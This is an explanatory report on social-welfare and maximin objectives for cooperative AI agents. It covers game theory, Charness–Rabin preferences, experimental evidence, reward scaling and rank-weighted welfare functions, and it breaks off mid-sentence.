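# Social-welfare and maximin objectives for cooperative AI agents

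## Background: games, payoffs and agents that learn

Social-welfare and maximin objectives are goals for an AI agent that depend partly on how other agents fare. The standard agent in economics and computer science maximises its own payoff. An agent with a social-welfare objective also gives weight to the sum of everyone's payoffs, and an agent with a maximin objective gives weight to the lowest payoff anyone receives. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin combined these three quantities in one formula to describe how people divide money in experiments, and designers of AI agents can use the same formula.

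AI agents increasingly meet other agents whose goals only partly match their own. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give an example from busy traffic. One car wants to cross several lanes, and another will make room only if the first commits to moving along instead of staying in its lane. Both gain from an arrangement, but each has reason to doubt the other. Much research on cooperating machines assumes that they all want the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues argue that the field also needs research on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

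### Two games

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of strategies. An agent's co-players are the other agents in the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with no binding agreement choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
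|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. Robert Axelrod used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments around 1980.

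If the co-player cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so an agent that maximises its own payoff defects. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it still defects. The same reasoning applies to the co-player, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. It is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would still be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Games in which self-interest leads to an outcome worse for all than cooperation are called social dilemmas. The Pareto criterion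 does not single out mutual cooperation, though. The outcome with payoffs of 5 and 0 also allows no Pareto improvement, because the defector gets less in every other outcome.

Whether the game is a dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but their sizes matter when they are added together. If the co-player defects, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and the co-player gains 4, so the sum rises from 2 to 5. If the co-player cooperates, the agent loses 2 and the co-player gains 3, so the sum rises from 5 to 6. The two would not do better by taking turns exploiting each other, since each would average only 2.5 a round, compared with 3 when both cooperate.

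In standard game theory, a player's payoffs already reflect everything the player cares about, including what happens to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two saints who want only to feed hungry children, but in different cities. They can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, two prisoners who valued each other's well-being would have different payoffs and so would be playing a different game.

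When designing agents, it helps to distinguish payoffs from utility. A payoff, written π, is what an agent itself receives from an outcome, leaving aside any concern for others. Utility is what the agent is designed to maximise, and it may include the payoffs of others. Whether an agent "gains" by changing its strategy depends on its utility, so the same table of payoffs can have different Nash equilibria for different agents. For example, two agents that both maximise the sum of payoffs each get a utility of 6 from mutual cooperation, 5 when only one of them cooperates and 2 from mutual defection, so neither gains by defecting.

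According to the same encyclopedia entry, a "solution" that tacitly alters the payoffs only substitutes a different game for the original. That is fair advice for someone predicting what people will do in a given situation, since nobody can give two prisoners new preferences. But a software designer decides what an agent maximises as part of building it.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In a typical version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting alone for a stag is worth 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and the stag equilibrium is better for both hunters.

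Here a player whose co-player hunts stag gains nothing by switching to hare, since the payoff would fall from 4 to 3. But each player may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If the co-player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a certain payoff of 3, so hunting stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. A player who considers the co-player's two moves equally likely therefore hunts hare, which is why game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant". Giving agents some concern for others can turn a prisoner's dilemma into this kind of game, in which cooperation is stable but not guaranteed.

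### Total welfare and the worst-off payoff

For n agents with payoffs π₁ to πₙ, total welfare is the sum π₁ + … + πₙ, and the worst-off payoff is the lowest payoff, min(π₁, …, πₙ). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is highest on both measures, with a total of 6 and a worst-off payoff of 3. When one agent exploits the other, the total is higher than under mutual defection (5 versus 2) but the worst-off payoff is lower (0 versus 1), so the two measures rank these outcomes in opposite order.

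The conflict reaches the top of the ranking in a simple problem of division. Suppose an operator can split computing time between two agents in three ways:

| Split | First agent | Second agent | Total welfare | Worst-off payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Total welfare is highest under A, where the agent that makes more of the computing time gets most of it. The worst-off payoff is higher under B. It is equally high under C, even though moving from C to B helps the first agent and harms nobody, so the minimum taken alone can miss a Pareto improvement. (Some fairness rules break such ties by comparing the next-lowest payoff.)

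Both measures also need payoffs on a common scale. If the first agent's payoff is measured in units four times as large, 10 becomes 2.5, 5 becomes 1.25, and both rankings reverse. B then has the higher total (5.25 against 4.5), and A has the higher minimum (2 against 1.25). The designer of a simulated game sets the units, but with real people, choosing the units means judging how much each person's gains count relative to the others'.

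The utilitarian rule, to maximise the sum, goes back to Jeremy Bentham. According to Broome's *Modern utilitarianism*, Bentham was the first to set out utilitarianism clearly, in 1789. John Harsanyi gave the rule an axiomatic defence in 1955. As Mongin (1994) restates it, if individuals and a social planner all follow expected-utility theory, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

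The Rawlsian rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Economists interpreted this as maximising the lowest payoff, and by 1974 they were applying it to income tax design.

### Two meanings of "maximin"

"Maximin" is short for maximising a minimum, and the term is used in two ways. A maximin objective aims to raise the lowest payoff among the agents in an outcome. A security strategy maximises the lowest payoff that one agent could receive, whatever its co-players do. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things".

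The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. An agent that cooperates may get 0, while one that defects gets at least 1, so the security strategy is to defect. Randomising does not help, because an agent that cooperates with probability q is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1 − q. A maximin objective can lead to the opposite move. If the co-player cooperates, an agent with this objective also cooperates, because the lower of the two payoffs is then 3, whereas it would be 0 if the agent defected.

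A security strategy makes most sense in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a competent opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff. In the stag hunt, it leads the agent to hunt hare for a guaranteed payoff of 3. It treats the other hunter as an opponent, even though both hunters would prefer to catch the stag together.

Rawls's own argument helped to confuse the cautious choice rule with his principle for the worst off. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, and he used the cautious choice rule to argue against utilitarianism from that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes that he later denied that the rule alone could justify his principle. An AI agent can have a maximin objective without being cautious on its own behalf, and most cautious agents have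 no such objective.

### Learning with several agents

The agents so far know the table of payoffs, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without it and learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10 if the episode never ends.

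In a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), several agents all act at each step. The next state depends on the current state and all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The prisoner's dilemma played once is a Markov game with one state and one step, so payoff, reward and return are the same number. In a longer game they can differ, and the agent with the lowest reward at one step may not have the lowest return at the end.

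Many of the methods for training such agents are policy-gradient methods. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and p(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. (Textbooks usually write the policy as π, which this report uses for payoffs.) The agent plays an episode, and for each action the algorithm computes G, the return from that step onward. It then moves the parameters a small step along G · ∇ log p(a | s), where the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely and G scales the step. Over many episodes, actions that led to high returns become more likely, and on average each step raises the expected return. Subtracting a baseline from G, such as the average return from that state, reduces the noise in the steps without changing their average direction. The method works with any reward signal, so a designer can replace the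 agent's own reward with a utility that depends on everyone's rewards.

The method does not give an agent a fixed target when its co-players are also learning. Engineers often train each agent as if the others were part of the environment. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, this is correct exactly when the other agents keep their policies fixed, so it fails when they are learning at the same time. For example, an agent may learn to cooperate with a cooperative partner while that partner is learning to exploit it.

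If all agents receive the same reward, none can gain at another's expense, and a central planner could treat the group as a single agent that picks a joint action. Agents that learn separately still have a coordination problem. Two robots meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but since the two solutions are equally good, the reward gives neither robot a reason to pick one over the other. A shared reward also makes it harder to tell which agents contributed, because a robot that stood idle earns as much as one that did the work. Separate rewards make each agent's contribution clearer, but they bring back the temptation to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Doubt about what other agents will do can also prevent cooperation. Garrido-Merchán lists among the known failures that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with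 the best payoffs, which in the stag hunt above means that the agents hunt hare.

Researchers often study separate rewards in two simulated worlds called Harvest and Cleanup. In both, several agents move about a grid, see only the part around them and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by taking the next apple, but if every agent does so, the apples soon run out. In Cleanup, a river gradually fills with waste, which slows the growth of apples and eventually stops it. Agents can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward and takes them away from the apples. Some versions of the two games also let agents fine one another, which lowers the reward of the agent imposing the fine as well.

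Harvest tests whether agents show restraint, and Cleanup tests whether any agent will do unrewarded work. In Cleanup, maximizing total welfare can also conflict with maximizing the worst-off agent's payoff, because the group may collect the most apples when a few agents only clean and get none.

### Whose payoffs count

The agents in Harvest and Cleanup don't act on anyone's behalf, so only their own rewards count as payoffs. Deployed agents, however, usually act for someone. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood model this as two games over the same choices, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the payoffs of the principals, the people the agents act for.

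In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn, with a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, with a payoff of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they split up instead, they get 6 and 2, which raises the total from 6 to 8 but lowers the worst-off car's payoff from 3 to 2. However, one of the passengers may prefer the beachfront road for its scenery, in which case the split could suit both passengers, and no function of the cars' payoffs would reveal this.

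Sourbut and colleagues call the mismatch between car and passenger a problem of control and the congestion a problem of cooperation, and they argue that good outcomes for the principals depend on solving both. Concern for other agents bears on cooperation, but if the agents' payoffs misstate what their principals want, even agents that are entirely considerate of one another can serve all of their principals badly. So when an agent bargains or drives on someone's behalf, the formula should use what that person receives as the agent's payoff.

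Dafoe and colleagues observe that machine agents will often act for particular humans and affect others, so even an accurate count of the principals can leave people out. Two pricing agents that keep each other's prices high are cooperating in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more. Tucker's prisoners likewise do best together by hiding a robbery from the prosecutor, and the payoff table omits the victim.

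## A utility function with three parts

Charness and Rabin's formula joins an agent's own payoff to the two measures of welfare:

V = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · [δ · worst-off payoff + (1 − δ) · total welfare]

The function comes from an appendix to Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), which offers it as a way to interpret the choices people made. Charness and Rabin fitted a simpler two-person model to the data, with one weight for when a person is ahead and another for when they are behind. The expression in square brackets scores an outcome without regard to which payoff is the agent's own. The weight δ, from 0 to 1, sets the balance in that score between the lowest payoff and the sum of all payoffs. The weight λ, also from 0 to 1, sets how much the score counts relative to the agent's own payoff. Each agent can have its own λ and δ. In an earlier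 draft, *Social Preferences* (2000), Charness and Rabin called such preferences "quasi-maximin", and some later papers use that name.

At λ = 0 the agent is self-interested and δ has no effect. At λ = 1 it gives its own payoff no extra weight, and it maximises total welfare if δ = 0 or the lowest payoff if δ = 1. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the agent is indifferent to a Pareto improvement that leaves the lowest payoff unchanged. Whenever λ is above 0 and δ is below 1, total welfare has some weight, so the agent prefers every Pareto improvement.

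The weights are easy to misread because the agent's own payoff enters more than once. It appears in the first term, in the total, and a third time if the agent is the worst off. Its combined weight is 1 − λδ when someone else is worst off and 1 when the agent is. A co-player's payoff has a weight of λ(1 − δ), which rises to λ if that co-player is worst off. When λ and δ are both 0.5, the agent's own payoff has a weight of 0.75 or 1 and each co-player's has 0.25 or 0.5, so λ = 0.5 does not mean that the agent cares half about itself and half about others.

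With those weights, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this to the agent:

| Outcome | Own payoff | Worst-off payoff | Total welfare | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

The temptation to defect has gone, but only just. Whatever the co-player does, the agent is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

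### From three terms to two weights

With only two agents, the formula reduces to something simpler. Call the agent's payoff π₁ and the co-player's π₂. If the agent is ahead, the co-player is worst off, so

V = (1 − λ)π₁ + λδπ₂ + λ(1 − δ)(π₁ + π₂) = (1 − λδ)π₁ + λπ₂.

If the agent is behind, its own payoff is the lowest, so

V = (1 − λ)π₁ + λδπ₁ + λ(1 − δ)(π₁ + π₂) = π₁ + λ(1 − δ)π₂.

In both lines the two coefficients add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by that number changes no ranking, since it is positive and the same in both cases, and it turns V into a weighted average of the two payoffs. The co-player's share of the weight is then

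- ρ = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when the agent is ahead,
- σ = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when the agent is behind.

With λ = δ = 0.5 the divisor is 1.25, so ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.2. With these weights, an agent that is ahead and stays ahead will give up 1 unit of payoff if the co-player gains more than 1.5 (0.6/0.4), while an agent that is behind will do so only if the co-player gains more than 4.

Raising λ raises both weights. Raising δ raises ρ and lowers σ, because it shifts weight toward whichever player has less. The ratio σ/ρ equals 1 − δ, so both parameters can be calculated from measured weights, with δ = 1 − σ/ρ and λ = ρ/(1 − σ). Only some pairs of weights correspond to values of λ and δ. These pairs form a triangle with corners at self-interest (ρ and σ both 0), total welfare (both ½) and the pure maximin objective (ρ = 1, σ = 0).

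### Rival preferences in the same space

Other theories of how people weigh each other's payoffs fit into the same two numbers.

| Preference | ρ, weight on the other when ahead | σ, weight on the other when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | negative | negative, at or below ρ |
| Inequity aversion | between 0 and 1 | negative |
| Social welfare | positive, up to 1 | positive, at or below ρ |

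A competitive agent wants to outdo its co-player and so puts a negative weight on the co-player's payoff everywhere. Inequity aversion, the best-known rival to Charness and Rabin's account, is a dislike of unequal payoffs in either direction. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave it its standard form in 1999. For two agents,

U = π₁ − α · max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β · max(π₁ − π₂, 0),

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Collecting terms gives σ = −α and ρ = β. The two theories therefore agree that an agent should help a co-player who has less. They disagree about one who has more.

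An older classification from psychology, social value orientation, sorts people by how they divide money or points between themselves and another person. A cooperative person maximises the joint gain, an altruistic person maximises the other's payoff, and a competitive person maximises their own lead over the other. The usual measures summarise each person by a single ratio between what they give and what they keep. In the ρ–σ space, this means that a person puts the same weight on the other's payoff whether ahead or behind, so everyone falls on the line ρ = σ, with cooperation at ½ and competition on the negative side. Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in *Social Preferences* that such measures cannot identify inequity aversion.

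Inequity aversion and social welfare lead to different decisions in a choice that Charness and Rabin gave to 26 people in Berkeley. The chooser receives 400 either way and decides whether a stranger receives 400 or 750. For an inequity-averse chooser with α = 0.5, the equal outcome has a utility of 400 and the unequal one a utility of 400 − 0.5 · 350 = 225, so this chooser destroys 350 that would have cost nobody anything. For a social-welfare chooser with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, the equal outcome is also worth 400, but the unequal one is worth 0.8 · 400 + 0.2 · 750 = 470, so the stranger gets the 750. An inequity-averse agent will even pay to destroy value. If the agent with α = 0.5 can choose between 200 for itself and 800 for the other, or nothing for either, it chooses nothing, because the unequal outcome has a utility of 200 − 0.5 · 600 = −100.

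That trait can protect a software agent from low offers, though it seems a poor one to build in. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers, and Fehr and Charness report that proposers often anticipate this, so responders get roughly 40% of the money on average. An agent with a Charness–Rabin utility accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it would lower the agent's own payoff and the total, and could not raise the minimum. A proposer that knows this can offer almost nothing.

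### What people chose

Charness and Rabin suspected that earlier experiments had made inequity aversion look stronger than it was. In the ultimatum game, a responder can hurt the proposer only by reducing inequality, and has a reason to do so only after a mean offer, so a rejection could reflect either a taste for equality or retaliation. To separate these motives, they designed 29 simple games and ran them with students and a few others in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999. The 467 participants made 1,697 decisions for real money. In the cleanest games, one person chose between two divisions and the other had no say. The chooser's payoff comes first in each pair.

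| First option | Second option | Effect of choosing the second | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | Other gains 350 at no cost | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | Other gains 350, chooser loses 25 | 48% and 50% (two sessions) |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | Other gains 400, chooser loses 100 | 73% |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | Other gains 400, chooser loses 100 | 33% |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | Other gains 400, chooser loses 400 | 22% |
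| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | Both lose everything | 0% |

About half the choosers in the second row paid to make someone else richer than themselves. Neither self-interest nor inequity aversion can explain that choice. It requires a σ of at least 1/15, since the chooser gives up 25 to move from equality to being 375 behind. In both the third and fourth rows, the chooser can give up 100 to give the other person 400, but in the fourth this leaves the chooser behind, and the share willing to do it falls by more than half. A ρ larger than σ predicts that drop, although one game ran in Berkeley and the other in Barcelona, so some of the difference may come from the participants. Nobody destroyed the unequal split of 200 and 800 when unprovoked. Still, 31% chose 400 each over 400 and 750, so some people do dislike being behind, at least when acting on that dislike costs them nothing.

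Of the 232 choices in these games, 97% are consistent with some weights in the social-welfare range. The figure is 75% for inequity aversion, 68% for self-interest and 60% for competitive preferences. This measure favors theories that permit a wide range of weights, because they often allow both options. Charness and Rabin therefore also tested each theory on only the choices where it permits a single answer. On this test, social-welfare preferences were right 87% of the time (54 of 62), self-interest 64%, competitive preferences 53% and inequity aversion 46%.

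When they fitted one pair of weights to all 903 decisions made by choosers and second movers, ρ came out at 0.42 and σ at −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Read back into the formula, that is a δ of about 1 and a λ of about 0.42: a person who cares about the minimum and hardly at all about the total. But the fit assumes that everyone shares the same preferences and sometimes errs. An average σ near zero can hide one group that pays to help the better-off and another that would rather hold them back. (Participants also withdrew help from people who had just acted selfishly, which no fixed pair of weights can express.)

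Two three-person games give more direct evidence about δ, because the chooser's own payoff was the same under both options. Asked to divide money between two strangers, 46% of 24 people chose 400 each over 750 and 375. In another group, 82% of 22 chose 400 each over 1,200 and 0. In the first game, choosing 400 each lowers the total by 325 and raises the minimum by 25, which increases the chooser's utility only if δ is above 0.93. In the second, it lowers the total by 400 and raises the minimum by 400, which increases utility only if δ is above 0.5. (Both calculations assume that the chooser's own payoff, which was hidden until the end and turned out to be 500, was not the lowest.) So nearly half of the first group acted as if the minimum were almost all that mattered, while about a fifth of the second acted as if the total mattered more than the minimum, though both groups were small.

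### Later tests

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, supported the three-part account by finding that concern for the total, concern for the minimum and selfishness together explain most choices. They also found that Fehr and Schmidt's theory seems to predict choices well mainly where it agrees with maximin. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) disputed the conclusion in a reply, *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*. Engelmann and Strobel's participants studied economics and business administration, and Fehr and Charness cite the Fehr, Naef and Schmidt team's finding that non-economists put substantially more weight on equality than economists do.

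Cox and Sadiraj (2005) posed a sharper challenge in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* by testing each half of the welfare term separately. In groups of four, one person chose what the other three would get and received $10 regardless of the choice. One set of choices kept the minimum constant and varied the total, and another kept the total constant and varied the minimum.

| Payoffs to the other three | Total welfare | Worst-off payoff | Share who chose it |
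|---|---|---|---|
| *Minimum constant* | | | |
| 0, 6, 6 | 22 | 0 | 15% |
| 0, 15, 15 | 40 | 0 | 70% |
| 0, 2, 33 | 45 | 0 | 15% |
| *Total constant* | | | |
| 0, 15, 15 | 40 | 0 | 6% |
| 3, 12, 15 | 40 | 3 | 88% |
| 4, 5, 21 | 40 | 4 | 6% |

Anyone with λ above 0 and δ strictly between 0 and 1 must pick the last row of each set. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that the choices of 85% of the participants in the first experiment and 94% in the second contradict the model. They are right about the exact formula, but the result is weaker evidence against the two concerns behind it, the total and the minimum. In the first set, 85% rejected the option with the lowest total, and in the second, 94% chose to raise the minimum above zero. Most participants refused to take 13 from someone with 15 to raise the total by 5, or to take 7 from the second-poorest person to give the poorest 1 more. The formula ignores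 that kind of harm because it counts other people's payoffs only through the minimum and the total. Charness and Rabin had conceded in a footnote that counting the whole distribution would be more realistic.

Cox and Sadiraj's results also count against inequity aversion. In a two-person game, both people started with $10, and one could send the other money, which tripled on the way. Every dollar sent left the sender further behind, yet 19 of 30 sent something. Many of them sent only part of their money, which is hard to explain with Charness and Rabin's formula too. The formula is linear on either side of equality, so the best choice under it is to send all or nothing, except at one exact combination of weights.

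The largest body of evidence, however, suggests that σ is negative. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters from 40 articles. The average dislike of being behind was 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64), and the average dislike of being ahead was 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). These averages correspond to ρ = 0.33 and σ = −0.47, a combination that no allowed values of λ and δ can produce. Some of this is probably retaliation, since in a closely related version of the analysis that Fehr and Charness cite, σ averages −0.73 in games of strategy and a smaller but still negative −0.27 where one person divides the money. The estimates also vary a great deal, and about 40% of those for the dislike of being behind are zero or lower.

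Differences between participants explain some of the conflict. Fehr and Charness compare studies that sort each participant into a type. In student samples, 7 to 12% of people were inequality-averse and 29 to 58% were selfish. In general-population samples, 23 to 68% were inequality-averse and only 5 to 20% were selfish. People whose weights are never negative, the type closest to Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences, averaged 37% among students and 19% in the general population. An experiment on undergraduates was therefore likely to find social-welfare preferences common and inequality aversion rare.

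Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) raise a more basic objection to every theory in the table of weights. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, they argue that no function of payoffs alone can describe how people behave. In one experiment they review, about 70% of people gave money to a stranger when they could only give or keep. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, the most common choice was to neither give nor take, and only 20% took the dollar. Some people must therefore have preferred giving to keeping in the first case and keeping to giving in the second, even though the payoffs from each choice were the same. Wording also matters, since people cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game".

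The three-part formula is a fair first approximation of how some people behave, but it is wrong for many others. A designer of AI agents uses it as an instruction instead. An agent that maximises V will follow the formula whether or not a typical Dane or Berkeley student would, so human data cannot settle which λ and δ to choose. For the designer, how the formula behaves in unusual cases matters more than how well it fits human behaviour, and two of those cases cause problems.

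### The sum grows with the group

The total gets larger as agents join and the minimum does not, so the same δ means different things in groups of different sizes. Take a fully disinterested agent (λ = 1) with δ = 0.9, which sounds like a strong commitment to the worst off. Suppose an action costs the worst-off agent 10 and gives N others 1 each. The score changes by

0.9 · (−10) + 0.1 · (N − 10) = 0.1N − 10,

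which is positive once N exceeds 100. The 101st small gain tips the balance, and the agent takes 10 from whoever has least. In a group of three, the two others would have to gain more than 50 each to justify the same loss. Raising δ to 0.99 only moves the threshold to 1,000. Charness and Rabin had no reason to worry about this, since their games had two or three players, but software agents may interact by the thousand.

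Using the mean instead of the total prevents many small gains from outweighing the worst-off agent's large loss. With N + 1 agents, the change in utility is now 0.9 · (−10) + 0.1 · (N − 10)/(N + 1). The fraction never reaches 1, so the change stays below −8.9 however many agents gain. The worst-off agent can still lose out, but in a large group the others would each have to gain more than about 90. The result therefore depends on the size of the typical gain and hardly at all on how many agents receive it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has a similar safeguard, because for n agents it divides the comparisons with others by n − 1.

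With the mean, the weight on each co-player shrinks as the group grows. Among 100 agents with λ = δ = 0.5, a co-player who is not the worst off has a weight of 0.0025, against 0.5025 for the agent's own payoff, so the agent will give up 1 only if that co-player gains more than 201. With the sum, the co-player must gain more than 3, whatever the size of the group. But in a large group the sum lets the others' combined payoffs outweigh the agent's own, even when λ is small. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0, an agent among 1,000 will give up 1 if the other 999 gain slightly more than 0.1 each. Which drawback is worse depends on whether the agent's choices mostly affect one other agent or everyone.

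A designer who switches to the mean should also recompute the two-agent weights. They become ρ = λ(1 + δ)/2 and σ = λ(1 − δ)/2, so λ = δ = 0.5 now gives 0.375 and 0.125 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. With these new weights, an agent that was indifferent in the prisoner's dilemma now prefers to defect.

Neither version specifies who belongs to the group. If one member's payoff is fixed at 0 and nobody else's can fall below that, the minimum is 0 in every outcome and the worst-off term does not affect the agent's choices. The first set of choices in Cox and Sadiraj's table has this structure. However high δ is, an agent facing it considers only the total, so it prefers payoffs of 2 and 33 for the remaining two people to 15 each.

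### Payoffs need a common scale

Charness and Rabin could add and compare payoffs because all payoffs within a session were converted to money at the same rate. Rewards in reinforcement learning have no common scale unless a designer supplies one. Multiplying a self-interested agent's reward by ten leaves its best policy unchanged, so engineers can rescale rewards to make training run more smoothly. Once other agents' utilities include that reward, rescaling it can change which agent counts as worst off, and therefore what those other agents try to do.

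In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the units of one agent's payoffs can lead to steady exploitation, even when both agents have the same concern for others. Suppose both agents have λ = δ = 0.5, which made each of them indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but the co-player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, to 50, 30, 10 and 0. If the co-player defects, the first agent's utility is now 12.5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting. If the co-player cooperates, it is 10.5 from cooperating and 3.75 from defecting. The first agent therefore always cooperates. The co-player always defects because its own payoffs are now much larger than the first agent's. Against a cooperator, it gets a utility of 37.5 from defecting and 24 from cooperating.

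Adding a constant to one agent's utility can also distort the objective. If one agent gets a fixed bonus of 10 in every outcome, every total rises by 10 and the ranking by total welfare doesn't change, but a different agent may now be worst off. Total welfare requires only that the agents' utilities share a common unit. The minimum, and any function that combines it with total welfare, also requires a common zero, a level at which one agent is as badly off as another.

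One remedy is to rescale each agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the example above, this restores the original symmetric game, which is right if the factor of ten was an accident of programming. But if the co-player's principal really has ten times as much at stake, rescaling removes a difference that should count.

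## Other ways to give weight to the worst off

Charness and Rabin's formula gives no special weight to the second-poorest agent, so it failed to predict what most of Cox and Sadiraj's participants chose. Economists and engineers use several other functions that respond to the whole distribution. A designer can replace the expression in square brackets with any of them, and λ still sets how much weight the agent gives the result.

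Three ways of dividing payoffs among three agents bring out the differences:

| Allocation | Payoffs | Total welfare | Worst-off payoff | Charness–Rabin social term, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 7, 12 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Y | 4, 4, 10 | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Z | 4, 5, 6 | 15 | 4 | 9.5 |

X has the highest total, and Y and Z have the same minimum. Charness and Rabin's term ranks Y above Z for every δ below 1, because Y has the higher total. A designer who prefers Z, where the second-poorest agent gets 5 instead of 4, cannot express that preference with any δ.

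### Weights by rank

Leximin compares the lowest payoffs first. If they tie, it compares the second-lowest, and so on. It ranks Z above Y, since 5 is more than 4, and puts X last. Unlike the plain minimum, it always ranks a Pareto improvement higher. A practical drawback is that a reinforcement learning agent needs a number to maximise, and no numerical score reproduces the leximin ranking over all possible payoffs (Endriss, 2018, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*).

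A generalised Gini function does produce a number. It sorts the payoffs from the lowest, π₍₁₎, to the highest, π₍ₙ₎, and gives each rank its own weight, with the largest weight on the lowest payoff:

G = w₁π₍₁₎ + w₂π₍₂₎ + … + wₙπ₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ.

With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, X scores 4.83, Y scores 5 and Z scores 4.67. Moving from Y to Z raises the middle payoff by 1 and lowers the top one by 4, so Z scores higher than Y once the second weight is more than four times the third. Endriss gives the weights 1, r, r² and so on, which approach leximin as r falls to zero. In this example, any r below 1/4 already gives the leximin ranking.

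Charness and Rabin's social term belongs to this family:

δπ₍₁₎ + (1 − δ)(π₍₁₎ + … + π₍ₙ₎) = π₍₁₎ + (1 − δ)(π₍₂₎ + … + π₍ₙ₎).

The worst-off agent has a weight of 1 and every other agent has a weight of 1 − δ. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains agents on a version whose weights fall at every rank, from the worst-off agent to the best-off.

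That change is enough to account for Cox and Sadiraj's results. One set of weights that works is 4, 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, for the four people in each group, including the chooser, who has a fixed $10. In the first set of choices, payoffs of 0, 15 and 15 to the others score 75, against 40 and 59 for the alternatives. In the second, 3, 12 and 15 score 81, against 75 and 72. Most participants chose these two options, though two majority choices are weak evidence.

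### The same functions as worst cases

Charness and Rabin's term also has a second reading. Give every agent a weight of 1 − δ, and let an adversary hand an extra weight of δ to one agent of its choice. To make the score as low as possible, the adversary picks whoever has least, so the social term equals

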